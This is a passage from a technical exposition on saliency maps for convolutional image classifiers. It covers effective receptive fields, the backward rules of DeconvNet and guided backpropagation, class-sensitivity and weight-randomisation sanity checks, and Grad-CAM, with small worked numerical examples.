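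Later measurements support the bell shape but cast doubt on the growth with depth. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field*, took networks trained on ImageNet and averaged positive gradients over photographs of birds. Their target was the mean of all channels at the central position of the last feature map, so it averages over filters instead of positions. They fitted a Gaussian to each result:

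| Network | Theoretical width in pixels | Fitted σ, horizontal | Fitted σ, vertical |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 435 | 76.5 | 73.7 |
| ResNet-34 | 899 | 96.1 | 97.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 427 | 64.8 | 62.2 |
| ResNet-101 | 971 | 60.1 | 60.7 |
| ResNet-152 | 1,451 | 60.6 | 58.7 |

The theoretical width more than triples from ResNet-50 to ResNet-152, while σ falls slightly. (The width of 427 for ResNet-50 differs from the 483 above because implementations of the network differ.) The small image width of 224 pixels could have limited σ, but *Scaling Up Your Kernels to 31x31* (2022) used images of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels and also found that the extra 3 × 3 layers of ResNet-152 hardly enlarged the effective field. Larger filters enlarged it much more.

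These fields are wide enough that, with a σ of 60, a pixel at the middle of the photograph's edge still has about a sixth of the central pixel's average gradient. The gradient is stronger towards the centre, but in a ResNet it falls off too gradually to explain a small, sharply bounded patch.

Kim and colleagues also found a checkerboard of strong and weak pixels inside the bell curve. A filter of width 3 with a stride of 2 covers every second pixel twice and the others once, and this imbalance builds up over several such layers. The checkerboard disappeared when Kim and colleagues widened these filters to an even number of pixels and trained the networks further. A regular grid in a unit's map is therefore more likely to come from the strides than from the photograph.

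The outline can also reflect the filters' shape. *Convolutional Networks with Oriented 1D Kernels* (2023) reports that long, thin filters stretched the effective field horizontally and vertically. The effective field can also depend on training. *Are Large Kernels Better Teachers than Transformers for ConvNets?* (2023) trained a network with 7 × 7 filters to imitate one with larger filters, and its effective field widened although its architecture stayed the same. *UniConvNet* (2025) tries to widen the field while keeping its bell shape.

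Almost all of this evidence concerns the central unit. *Unveiling the Spatial-temporal Effective Receptive Fields of Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) notes that most studies measure only there, and *Context-Guided Semantic Alignment for Feature Fusion Networks* (2026) also measures the central unit at each stage of ResNet-50, using 5,000 photographs. Averages also hide how much single maps vary. *A General Decoupled Learning Framework for Parameterized Image Operators* (2019) compared positions in a network that smooths images while preserving strong edges. The effective receptive field at a strong edge stayed small at every smoothing setting, while at a point away from any edge it grew with the setting and stayed mostly within the object's boundary. That network outputs an image instead of a label, so the sizes may not carry over to classifiers, but the comparison shows that map width can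 vary with position within the same architecture.

### Finding images that excite a unit

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, chose which photographs to map by how strongly the network responded to them. They picked feature maps at random in layers 2 to 5 of a network trained on ImageNet and searched the validation photographs for the nine strongest activations of each. Each activation belongs to one position on one photograph, so the search determined both. For each of the nine, they kept that activation, set all the others in the layer to zero, and projected the result back to the pixels with DeconvNet. They printed each projection next to the matching patch of the photograph.

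*A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2016) groups DeconvNet and gradient saliency together because both start from an activation of interest and work back through the layers. Their backward rules differ, but the selector works the same way in both. Keeping one activation is equivalent to using a selector whose only non-zero entry is the activation's value instead of 1. With the plain gradient, this difference changes only the brightness of the map.

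Descriptions of this step do not always distinguish a unit from a filter. According to *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), users of DeconvNet typically leave a single neuron non-zero. *How convolutional neural network see the world* (2018), a survey, describes keeping the target neuron's whole feature map. The two procedures give different results on the four-pixel image. Keeping only filter A's strongest activation, 2, gives the plain gradient map (2, −2, 0, 0). Keeping the whole feature map weights each unit by its activation and gives (2, −1, −1, 0). Both differ from the map for the filter's sum, (1, 0, −1, 0).

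Much of what a viewer learns from such a display comes from the search that chose the photographs. If all nine show dogs' faces, the viewer already suspects a dog-face detector, and any method that traces the outlines in a photograph will seem to confirm it. Mahendran and Vedaldi point out that the backward pass receives both the selector and the ReLU and pooling states that the photograph produced. Because the search chose a photograph that excites the unit, those states already contain indirect information about the unit. Zeiler and Fergus observed a related effect when they tracked the strongest activation of a feature map through training. The projection sometimes changed abruptly because a different photograph now produced the strongest activation.

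One of their examples suggests that a projection can help show what a feature map responds to when the image patches don't make it obvious. The nine patches for a feature map in layer 5 appeared to have little in common, but the projections highlighted the grass in the background instead of the objects in front. A viewer could perhaps have noticed the grass in the patches, but the projections made it much easier.

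To check their projections, Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across three photographs and recorded the total activity of the strongest feature map in layer 5. The activity dropped sharply when the square covered the region shown in the projection. This is better evidence than the projection alone, because it measures the effect of covering that part of the photograph. However, they summed the activity over all positions, so the test supports a claim about the filter but provides little evidence about the single unit behind the projection.

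### Which position to choose

For a given photograph, the user still has to choose a position. The usual choice is the position with the strongest response, which suits asking what excited the filter most. This position follows the object from one photograph to another, but it can also jump after a small edit. On the four-pixel image, filter A responds most strongly at position 1. Brightening pixel 2 from 1 to 2 lowers that response from 2 to 1 and raises the response at position 2 from 1 to 2, so the map for the strongest unit switches from (1, −1, 0, 0) to (0, 1, −1, 0). A user who wants to compare maps before and after an edit should keep the original position.

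Choosing a location of interest makes more sense when the question concerns a particular object, such as a road sign. The user then has to convert the object's pixel coordinates into a position on the feature map. In the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, position u is centred at pixel 16u + 7.5. For a sign centred at pixel row 100 and column 180, the nearest unit is at row 6, column 11, so the Captum selector for filter 300 would be `(300, 6, 11)`. Araujo and colleagues warn that some networks have parallel paths that are misaligned, so a unit has no single consistent centre.

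It is reasonable to match a unit to the centre of its receptive field, even though the field is large. *Do Convnets Learn Correspondence?* (2014) examined a network whose units have receptive fields at least 99 pixels wide from the third convolutional layer on. It averaged the image regions that produced similar features and found that their colours agreed specifically at the centres. The chosen filter may still output zero at the sign, in which case the user needs the gradient of its value before the ReLU.

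The most thorough option is to compute a map for every position. For one filter in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, this takes 196 backward passes, or fewer if the user skips units whose value after the ReLU is zero. Separate maps can show that a filter responds to a dog's ear at one position and to a cushion at another, which a single map for the filter's mean would merge. In a first layer, separate maps add nothing, because every active unit has the same map shifted to a different place. In a deep layer, neighbouring maps may repeat one another, since the receptive fields of adjacent units in VGG-16's last convolutional layer share 180 of their 196 pixel columns. A sample of widely spaced positions may then show most of the variety with far fewer backward passes.

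## Does the map change when the chosen unit changes?

Choosing a target is useful only if the choice changes the map. If the maps for "dog" and "sofa" on one photograph look the same, they cannot show what affects one score but not the other. Target sensitivity is how much a map changes when the target changes and the image stays the same. Several groups have measured it, and their results depend heavily on how the saliency method passes its signal back through a ReLU.

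### Three backward rules

Here, u is the value that entered a ReLU in the forward pass, ŷ is the signal that arrives from the layer above in the backward pass, and x̂ is the signal passed to the layer below. The expression 1[u > 0] equals 1 if u is positive and 0 otherwise. The last column of the table shows the result of applying each rule to four ReLUs with u = (4, −1, 2, −6) and ŷ = (−3, 7, 5, −2).

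| Backward rule | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | x̂ = ŷ × 1[u > 0] | (−3, 0, 5, 0) |
| DeconvNet | x̂ = ŷ × 1[ŷ > 0] | (0, 7, 5, 0) |
| Guided backpropagation | x̂ = ŷ × 1[u > 0] × 1[ŷ > 0] | (0, 0, 5, 0) |

At each ReLU, the plain gradient passes a signal back only where the image activated the ReLU. DeconvNet passes back only positive signals, whether or not the image activated the ReLU. Guided backpropagation, which *Striving for Simplicity* introduced, applies both conditions. Mahendran and Vedaldi study the same combination under the name DeSaliNet.

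Simonyan and colleagues compared DeconvNet with the gradient layer by layer and showed that they differ only at the ReLU. Both treat convolutions the same way. At a max pooling layer, both send the signal to the same input, because DeconvNet records the positions of the largest values, called switches, during the forward pass. AlexNet's rescaling layers are a small exception because DeconvNet passes the signal through them unchanged, but Mahendran and Vedaldi found that this makes little difference.

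Only the plain rule gives the gradient of the target. The other two rules remove negative signals at every ReLU during the backward pass, so their maps do not depend linearly on the selector p. In the four-pixel network, the guided map for z₁ is (2, 0, −2, 0). Changing the target to −z₁ would only reverse the signs of a gradient map, but it changes the guided map to (0, 0, −1, 1), which highlights a different pair of pixels.

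The three rules give these maps for the network's two class scores:

| Backward rule | Map for z₁ | Map for z₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | (2, 0, −1, −1) | (−1, 0, 0, 1) |
| DeconvNet | (2, 0, 0, −2) | (−1, 0, 0, 1) |
| Guided backpropagation | (2, 0, −2, 0) | (0, 0, −1, 1) |

The two DeconvNet maps have opposite signs but look identical when shown as rescaled magnitudes. Neither map depends on the image, because DeconvNet uses only the max-pooling locations from the forward pass and this network has no max pooling.

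Guided backpropagation still gives the two classes different maps here, because each class has a positive weight for only one filter. The map for z₁ comes entirely from filter A and the map for z₂ from filter B. In a network with hundreds of filters, each class has positive weights for many of them, so the maps can be much more alike.

### Switching units in AlexNet

Mahendran and Vedaldi ran AlexNet on a photograph of a house, then changed only the selector, keeping the ReLU masks (the record of which ReLUs were on) and pooling switches from that run fixed. They selected the most active unit, another unit chosen at random from those that gave a non-blank picture, or a mixture of all units with random non-negative weights. They tried each choice at the last pooling layer and at the class scores, with all three backward rules.

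The pictures barely differed when the chosen unit changed, particularly at the class scores, even with the plain gradient. Mahendran and Vedaldi conclude that the masks and switches largely determine the result, so such pictures provide little information about individual units, especially deep ones. In their view, the plain gradient and guided backpropagation highlight whatever foreground object the network has detected, whichever class the user selects.

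Their segmentation experiment is consistent with this. They computed maps for the highest class score on 4,276 photographs and used GrabCut, a colour-based segmentation algorithm, to turn each map into an outline of the object. They scored each outline by dividing the area it shared with the true outline by the combined area of both. With AlexNet, the plain gradient scored 57.1%, guided backpropagation 55.6% and DeconvNet 48.3%. A fixed blob used in place of the map scored 46.3%.

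The network had learned only 215 of the 445 object categories. The other categories had no correct class score to select, yet the method still worked well on the collection as a whole. This is only indirect evidence that the map is insensitive to the chosen class, because the score for a similar class could depend on the same object.

Mahendran and Vedaldi trained a separate network to reconstruct photographs from AlexNet's output, masks and switches, to find out how much information about a photograph the masks and switches contain. With both masks and switches, the reconstruction error was 15% lower than with switches alone and 46% lower than with masks alone. They compare this information to the phase of a Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves. The phase records where the waves line up, and a photograph's edges remain recognisable if the phase is kept but the strengths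 of the waves are randomised.

### Switching classes in VGG-16

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) came to a different conclusion about the plain gradient in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*. They ran VGG-16 on a photograph of a tabby cat and computed maps for the highest-scoring class and for randomly chosen classes, such as class 482. The plain gradient maps were noisy and changed greatly from class to class. The maps from DeconvNet and guided backpropagation showed the cat much more clearly but hardly changed.

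They then took 10,000 ImageNet photographs, chose two class scores at random for each, and measured the Euclidean distance between the maps for those two scores. The average distance was much larger for the plain gradient than for DeconvNet or guided backpropagation. In the trained network, it was slightly larger for DeconvNet than for guided backpropagation.

Nie and colleagues also altered a photograph of a panda almost invisibly so that VGG-16 labelled it "busby", a tall fur hat. The plain gradient map changed significantly, while the other two maps stayed almost the same. Nie and colleagues present this as further confirmation that the plain gradient is sensitive to the class. But the alteration changes the ReLU states as well as the predicted class, so the test cannot separate the effect of changing the target from the effect of changing the image.

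### Why the experiments disagree about plain gradients

Conflicting citations of Mahendran and Vedaldi partly obscure this disagreement. Nie and colleagues cite their work among earlier studies that found the plain gradient very sensitive to the class. *There and Back Again* (Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues, 2020), which Vedaldi co-wrote, correctly summarises the same work as finding all three methods insensitive.

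The two groups' results likely differ because they compared the maps in different ways. Mahendran and Vedaldi judged a few examples by eye, after an adjustment that compresses extreme values in each picture, while Nie and colleagues averaged numerical distances over thousands of images. Fixing the masks and switches does not explain the difference. The forward pass sets them and does not depend on the target, so Nie and colleagues also compared classes with the same masks and switches.

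Two maps can highlight the same region and still be far apart numerically. For example, the maps (5, −4, 0, 0) and (−4, 5, 0, 0) have a Euclidean distance of 12.7, almost the largest possible for two maps of this strength. But both highlight pixels 1 and 2, and their absolute values are only 1.4 apart. On a photograph, the speckle could similarly change from class to class while the bright area stays on the same object. Mahendran and Vedaldi would then call the maps similar, while Nie and colleagues would measure a large distance.

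The networks and targets also differed. A mixture of units with no negative mixing weights keeps whatever the units' maps have in common, whereas a mixture with both positive and negative weights can cancel it. This could explain why the mixture's map looked familiar, but not why the map for a single random unit did. Neither group repeated the other's experiment, so the explanation is uncertain.

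A large distance between the maps for different outputs does not show that the maps are informative. Nie and colleagues found that plain gradient maps also changed much more than those from the other methods in an untrained VGG-16. These maps could not show which pixels were evidence for a class, because the network's class outputs had no meaning.

### Correlations and photographs with several objects

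Rebuffi and colleagues took 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one per class, and compared the VGG-16 map for the highest-scoring class with the map for the lowest-scoring class. They measured similarity by rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps rank the pixels in the same order, −1 if the order is reversed and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. They wanted a value near 0 because the lowest-scoring class is normally absent from the photograph.

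For guided backpropagation, the correlation between the two classes' maps was close to 1 at every layer tested. For the gradient, the correlation was negative when the signed values were summed over the channels at each position, so where one class's map was positive, the other's tended to be negative. Displaying only magnitudes hides this contrast, because two exactly opposite maps have a correlation of −1 as signed values but 1 as magnitudes.

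*Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* (2020) ran a similar comparison on two datasets and two trained networks, using Pearson correlation. Guided backpropagation again did worst. For one photograph, it produced almost identical maps for the most confident label, "cat", and the least confident, "bed". The plain gradient did better than Integrated Gradients but worse than Grad-CAM, whose correlation was near zero or negative.

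These comparisons use a class that is probably absent. A harder test is a photograph with two objects, where each class has its own correct region. Rebuffi and colleagues used the Pointing Game, which computes a map for each class in a photograph and counts a hit if the brightest point lies on an object of that class or within 15 pixels of it. On the difficult photographs, the object covers less than a quarter of the picture and at least one other class is present. The table gives the accuracy at each method's best layer:

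| Method | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Always pointing at the centre | 42.4% | 42.4% |
| Guided backpropagation | 53.0% | 67.9% |
| Plain gradient | 66.4% | 70.3% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.0% | 82.3% |
| Gradient × activation | 74.5% | 81.9% |

The plain gradient did much better than guided backpropagation on VGG-16, but only slightly better on ResNet-50. Its best maps came from hidden layers, so these results do not describe ordinary pixel-level maps. Rebuffi and colleagues find that features closer to the input are less specific to a class, which is one reason to expect weaker class differences in pixel-level maps.

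Meta-saliency is a method proposed to make maps more sensitive to the chosen class. It takes one small training step towards that class before computing the map, so the map describes a slightly altered network. The step brought the correlation between the maps for the highest- and lowest-scoring classes closer to zero for nearly all the saliency methods tested, but it requires an extra forward and backward pass.

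*Mutual Information Preserving Back-propagation* (2021) compared maps for "bull mastiff" and "tiger cat" on a photograph of a dog and a cat. Smoothed gradients responded to the choice of class better than three other backpropagation methods, but their "tiger cat" map still highlighted the dog as well as the cat.

In the same work, Deep Taylor Decomposition, another method that passes a modified signal backwards, sometimes produced almost identical maps for the two classes. In other cases, one class had a negative score and its map was completely blank, which made the distance between the maps large. Averaging these distances would make the method look sensitive to the choice of class, even though it never showed different evidence for the two classes.

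### Why guided backpropagation returns the image

Nie and colleagues use a theorem about an untrained network to explain why guided backpropagation produces clear pictures that stay almost the same when the class changes. The network has one convolutional layer with a ReLU, followed by a dense layer that produces the class scores. They prove that with enough filters, guided backpropagation approximately returns the input image for every class.

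Let y_j be the patch of the image at position j, written as a list of p numbers, and let w_i be the weights of filter i. Let v_ijk be the dense layer's weight between filter i's unit at position j and class k. The score for class k is

f_k = Σ_i Σ_j v_ijk × max(0, w_i · y_j)

The guided map is a sum of contributions placed back at their patch positions. The contribution at position j is

Σ_i max(0, v_ijk) × 1[w_i · y_j > 0] × w_i

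The factor max(0, v_ijk) appears because guided backpropagation removes negative signals. The factor 1[w_i · y_j > 0] keeps only the filters that the patch activates, and each of these filters contributes a copy of its weights.

A filter is active when its weights point at least partly in the same direction as the patch. In a large random collection, active filters lean equally often to either side of that direction, so their sideways parts cancel and their sum points along the patch.

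Eight filters of width 2 are enough to see the effect. Suppose their weights are all combinations of −1, 0 and 1 except (0, 0), and the class has a weight of 1 for each filter. The patch (3, 1) activates (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1), which add up to (3, 1), the same as the patch. With so few filters, the match is only rough for most other patches. For example, (3, 2) activates the same four filters, so the sum is again (3, 1).

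The class drops out because of the positive dense weights. If all weights come independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation c, then

average of max(0, v) = c/√(2π), for every class

average of 1[w · y > 0] × w = c/√(2π) × y/‖y‖

‖y‖ is the length of the patch, the square root of the sum of its squared values. Each class has positive weights for a different random half of the units, but with many filters, any such half gives almost the same total. Multiplying the two averages gives c²/(2π) × y_j/‖y_j‖ at position j. The overlapping patches add up to roughly the original image.

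The last step needs an extra assumption because dividing by ‖y‖ removes each patch's strength. In the eight-filter example, (6, 2) is twice as bright as (3, 1) but activates the same filters and gives the same result. The corrected proof of 2020 therefore assumes that all patches have the same length, and it ignores the borders, where fewer patches overlap. Patches in real photographs differ in length, so the theorem predicts a picture with the right local patterns but the wrong relative brightness.

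The plain gradient behaves differently because it keeps the negative weights of the dense layer. Positive and negative weights are equally likely, so the map averages to zero at every pixel, leaving only random noise. Choosing another class gives different noise because its random weights are different. DeconvNet without max pooling also gives noise. It removes negative signals but passes positive ones back through every filter, whether or not the patch activated it, so the filters' random weights cancel.

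### How many filters, and what max pooling adds

The number of filters needed grows with p/ε², where p is the number of weights in each filter and ε is the acceptable error. For 3 × 3 filters on a colour image, p is 27, and Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand to a few thousand filters are enough for an error of 0.1. A dense layer would need far more units, because each unit has a weight for every pixel.

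A test of this prediction used the tabby photograph. An untrained convolutional network with 256 filters of 7 × 7 produced a recognisable guided picture, while a network with a dense hidden layer of 4,096 units produced noise. Even with 70,000 hidden units and a smaller image, the dense network did not match a convolutional network with 64 filters. Clear pictures therefore depend on small filters as well as on the backward rule.

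Max pooling gives DeconvNet the image information it otherwise lacks. After a ReLU, the largest value in a pooling window is usually positive, so the switch, which records that value's position, usually points to an active unit. Sending the signal there has nearly the same effect as the forward mask in guided backpropagation. When Nie and colleagues added max pooling to the untrained network, DeconvNet produced a recognisable cat instead of noise.

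The match is inexact because a window can contain only zeros, in which case the switch selects an inactive unit, or several active units, of which pooling keeps only one. Nie and colleagues suggest that these errors cause the texture-like patterns in DeconvNet pictures.

Adding more random layers changes little, because the signals that reach the first layer of a deep untrained network are still approximately independent and Gaussian. With an untrained VGG-16, guided backpropagation and DeconvNet produced recognisable pictures, while the plain gradient produced noise.

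### From random weights to trained ones

The theorem does not cover trained networks, whose weights are neither random nor independent, but Nie and colleagues offer a less formal argument for them. Trained filters respond to a limited range of patterns, so some patches activate very few filters and are lost. First-layer edge detectors, for example, remove smooth areas, and later layers remove more of the background, so guided backpropagation recovers only part of the image.

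To explain why the class still has little effect, Nie and colleagues plotted the weights of two randomly chosen units in VGG-16's first dense layer. The two histograms were nearly identical. They infer that all units in this layer have almost the same guided map, so any positive combination of them gives nearly the same map, and so does any class.

The inference from the weight histograms is weaker than the theorem. A histogram shows how often each weight value occurs, but not which inputs have that weight, so two units could have identical histograms and respond to opposite corners of the photograph. The inference also rests on only two units in one network.

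Nie and colleagues provide better support with their experiments on partly trained networks. They loaded VGG-16's trained weights up to a chosen layer and left the later layers random. The more convolutional layers had trained weights, the more of the background disappeared from the map. Once the trained weights extended to the first convolution of block 5, loading them into the dense layers as well hardly changed the map. Guided backpropagation therefore depends on what the convolutional layers learned, but very little on the dense layers that distinguish the classes.

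Randomising only the first convolution, while keeping the trained weights in every other layer, made the picture blurry. Randomising only the first convolution of block 3 gave a sharp picture that showed much of the background. Randomising only the first convolution of block 5 gave a sharp picture without the background.

### Randomising the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) turned this kind of comparison into a general test. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones and compared the maps before and after. If a map stays the same after the network has lost everything it learned, the map cannot help anyone find errors in that network.

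The randomisation test is closely related to switching units. Randomising only the last dense layer leaves all ReLU masks and pooling switches below it unchanged, because the forward pass reaches that layer last. Each new class score is a random mixture, with positive and negative weights, of the same units as before, so for the layers below, this amounts to choosing a new selector. Randomising lower layers also changes the masks, so it tests dependence on the network as a whole.

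In the cascading version of the test, Adebayo and colleagues randomised one layer or block after another, from the output down to the input. This took 17 steps for Inception v3, an ImageNet network. In the independent version, they randomised a single layer and left the others as they were. They also used smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, but the guided map showed no change at any stage. In one example, guided maps of a hand X-ray looked almost identical whether the network had been trained to estimate bone age or had random weights. Nie and colleagues' pictures suggest that this does not hold for every network, since training visibly removed background from the guided maps of VGG-16.

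The result again depends on how similarity is measured. For Integrated Gradients and the gradient multiplied by the pixel values, the correlation of signed values fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The correlation of magnitudes stayed higher, and the outline of a bird remained visible after several steps because the pixel values contain it.

Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks memorised more than 95% of the training images. These networks could only guess on new images. Their plain gradient maps differed substantially from those of networks trained on the correct labels. The guided maps changed too, but they still gave positive values to most of a handwritten digit, so a viewer could easily accept them as explanations.

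Passing these tests does not prove that a plain gradient map shows evidence for a class. Adebayo and colleagues point out that even one random 3 × 3 filter, followed by a ReLU and a sum over all positions, can produce a gradient map that looks like the output of an edge detector. This happens because the set of active units around a pixel changes at an edge, so some of the structure in a map can come from convolution itself. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) therefore treats the randomisation test as a minimum requirement.

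### Methods that forget the target

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found that the problem extends well beyond guided backpropagation. They tested VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small network on 200 images each. Most methods with modified backward rules, including DeconvNet and several forms of layer-wise relevance propagation, ignored the weights of later layers. The only exception was DeepLIFT, which compares the image with a reference image.

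Many of these methods divide a unit's importance among its inputs in proportion to their positive contributions, so passing the signal down through one layer means multiplying it by a matrix with no negative entries. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix with only one output direction. The choice of target can then change the strength of the map but not its pattern.

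A small case makes the effect visible. Suppose each layer has two units and sends two thirds of a unit's signal to the matching unit below and one third to the other:

| Layers passed | Signal from target 1 | Signal from target 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.667, 0.333) | (0.333, 0.667) |
| 2 | (0.556, 0.444) | (0.444, 0.556) |
| 5 | (0.502, 0.498) | (0.498, 0.502) |

After five layers, the two targets give almost identical maps. If the shares could be negative, the maps could stay different. For example, with shares of 2 and −1 instead of two thirds and one third, target 1 gives (2, −1) after one layer and (5, −4) after two, while target 2 gives (−1, 2) and (−4, 5).

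This theorem does not apply to guided backpropagation, because that method keeps the negative filter weights and removes negative signals instead. Sixt and colleagues attribute the method's failure to the mechanism that Nie and colleagues describe. In their test on VGG-16, randomising only the last dense layer left the guided map unchanged.

They also sent random signals backwards from different layers and used cosine similarity to measure how closely the results lined up further down. The signals converged with every modified method they analysed except DeepLIFT. They do not converge this way with the plain gradient, which counts against extending Mahendran and Vedaldi's finding to plain gradients in general. However, the random signals contained negative values, unlike Mahendran and Vedaldi's mixtures.

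### Objections and recent tests

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the outcome of a randomisation test depends on the images. If a photograph contains one large object, trained and untrained networks may both give maps that follow its outline. Its experiments therefore used constructed images with two objects, such as a shape and a digit, and one network was trained to name the shape and another to name the digit. Both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label, and their maps differed visibly from those of an untrained network. On these images, the test gave no reason to prefer the plain gradient.

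This result is compatible with the class-switching experiments because it compares different networks, whereas those experiments compare different outputs of one network. A network trained only to classify digits can develop convolutional filters that do not respond to shapes, and guided backpropagation depends on those filters. A network trained to recognise both shapes and digits needs filters for both, so its guided backpropagation map may show both, whichever class the user selects.

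*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) interprets the modified methods more favourably, arguing that their maps represent the image information the network uses to decide, rather than a score for each pixel. It also notes that such methods have helped to detect spurious correlations, and criticises earlier theories for describing known failures without predicting new ones. Even under this interpretation, a map that hardly changes between "dog" and "sofa" cannot show which information matters for which class.

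Researchers still use the cascading test for new architectures. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to HiT, an image classifier that uses a transformer instead of convolutions. The maps changed considerably as the weights became random, although they stayed more similar by Pearson correlation than by rank correlation. This test shows that the maps depend on the trained weights, but it does not compare the maps for two classes on the same photograph.

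*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists modified backward rules among the hidden choices that can invalidate an explanation, and gives guided backpropagation as its example of a method that fails sanity checks. A caption therefore needs to name the backward rule as well as the network and the class. For the same photograph and class, the plain rule gives the gradient of the class score, while the guided rule may give little more than a filtered copy of the photograph.

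## Tracing a class through its filters to the pixels

A class score depends on the pixels only through the layers between them, so the chain rule gives exactly how the maps for units in those layers combine to form the map for the class.

### The class map as a weighted sum

Choose a hidden layer and write h_j for its units. If every path from the image to the class score S_c passes through that layer, then

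∇S_c = Σ_j (∂S_c/∂h_j) ∇h_j

Here ∇h_j is the saliency map of unit j, and the map's weight is the gradient of the class score with respect to that unit. A unit with a weight of zero adds nothing to the class map, even if its own map is bright.

In the four-pixel network, z₁ = 2a − b, so every unit of filter A has a weight of 2 and every unit of filter B a weight of −1. The maps for the two filters' sums are ∇a = (1, 0, −1, 0) and ∇b = (0, 0, −1, 1), which gives

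∇z₁ = 2∇a − ∇b = (2, 0, −2, 0) − (0, 0, −1, 1) = (2, 0, −1, −1)

This is the class map from the earlier calculation, but splitting it by filter shows two opposing effects at pixel 3. Brightening the pixel lowers the score at a rate of 2 through filter A and raises it at a rate of 1 through filter B, while the class map shows only the net effect.

Whole-filter maps are enough to build the class map here because the network sums each feature map before the dense layer, which gives all units of a filter the same weight. The same is true of the last feature maps in ResNet-50, which the network averages before its dense layer. VGG-16's dense layers have separate weights for each position. If a class score were twice filter A's first unit plus its second unit, its map would be 2 × (1, −1, 0, 0) + (0, 1, −1, 0) = (2, −1, −1, 0), which is not a multiple of ∇a. In VGG-16 the class map is always a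 weighted sum of unit maps, but usually not of filter maps.

The condition about paths matters in residual networks, where shortcuts carry values past some layers. If a shortcut added 3x₄ to z₁, the class map would gain (0, 0, 0, 3), which neither filter's map contains. In a ResNet, the formula therefore holds at the output of a block, where the shortcut rejoins, but not at a layer inside the block.

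It also requires the plain gradient. With guided backpropagation, the map for z₁ contains only filter A's share.

### Two questions about a filter

In the formula, the map ∇h_j shows which pixels drive a unit, and the weight ∂S_c/∂h_j shows how the class score responds to that unit. A filter map contains only ∇h_j, so it can show that a filter responds to a dog's ear, but not whether the ear raises, lowers or has no effect on the "dog" score.

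Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) borrow two terms from neuroscience in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*. They use "receptive field" for a unit's sensitivity to the input and "projective field" for its effect on the output. They call the combination of the two the unit's contribution.

The same division appears in software. In Captum, `NeuronGradient` takes a unit selector and no class, while `NeuronConductance` takes both.

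### Grad-CAM: a class target read at a convolutional layer

Grad-CAM combines the class's weights with the filters' activations and never goes back to the pixels. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, start from the score y^c of a class, before softmax. They set the backward signal to 1 for that class and 0 for all others, and pass it back as far as a chosen convolutional layer, usually the last. There they average the gradient over the Z positions of each feature map A^k, which gives one weight per filter:

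α_k = (1/Z) Σ_ij ∂y^c/∂A^k_ij

They then multiply each feature map by its weight, add up the results, and set negative values to zero:

L = ReLU(Σ_k α_k A^k)

In the four-pixel network, the weights for class 1 are 2 and −1, and the feature maps after the ReLU are (2, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 2). The weighted sum is (4, 2, −2), and the final ReLU leaves (4, 2, 0). A program would then stretch the values for these three positions to cover four pixels.

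The target of a Grad-CAM map is the class, even though the software takes a convolutional layer as an argument. The layer only determines where in the network the program computes the map, and all of the layer's filters contribute to it.

| Picture | Target | Values belong to |
|---|---|---|
| Class saliency map | Class score | Pixels |
| Filter saliency map | Filter's mean response | Pixels |
| Grad-CAM | Class score | Positions in a convolutional layer |
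| Activation map | None | Positions in a convolutional layer |

Selvaraju and colleagues point out that y^c can be any differentiable output, such as a word in a caption. A user could also replace y^c with a filter and read the map at an earlier layer.

For ImageNet's localisation task, Grad-CAM draws a box around the largest connected area where the map exceeds 15% of its maximum. With VGG-16, the top-1 localisation error was 56.5%, against 61.1% for the saliency maps of Simonyan and colleagues. Both methods used the same classifier, so the gap comes from the maps and the way of drawing boxes. These results can't separate the two effects, because the saliency maps went through GrabCut and the Grad-CAM maps did not.

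Averaging over positions can hide a filter's influence on a class score. If the score were three times filter A's first unit minus three times its third, the average weight would be zero and the filter would drop out of the map. Results from Melander and colleagues suggest that this is a real concern in early layers. In ResNet-50, they found that early channels with large positive contributions to the output also tended to have large negative ones at other positions, and that this correlation weakened in deeper layers. One weight per filter describes such early channels poorly, which may help explain why Selvaraju and colleagues found Grad-CAM much worse at separating classes in shallow layers.

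Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the stretched Grad-CAM map by the guided backpropagation map to get finer detail. For "tiger cat" it shows the cat's stripes, which the Grad-CAM paper describes as important for predicting that kind of cat. This is doubtful, given the evidence that the guided backpropagation map hardly changes with the class. The stripes would probably appear in it for any label. Only the coarse location, which comes from the Grad-CAM map, is specific to "tiger cat".

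### Ranking filters by their effect on a class

Grad-CAM combines all the filters into one heatmap. To find out which filters matter, a user has to keep each filter's weight separate and decide whether to measure sensitivity or contribution.

Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018), in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, measure sensitivity. They split the network at a layer into a first part h, which turns an image x into activations z, and a second part g, which turns the activations into the output of interest. The influence of unit j is

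χ_j = ∫ (∂g/∂z_j at z = h(x)) P(x) dx

where P is a distribution of images. For a single photograph, this is just the weight from the chain rule. For all photographs of a class, it is the average weight.

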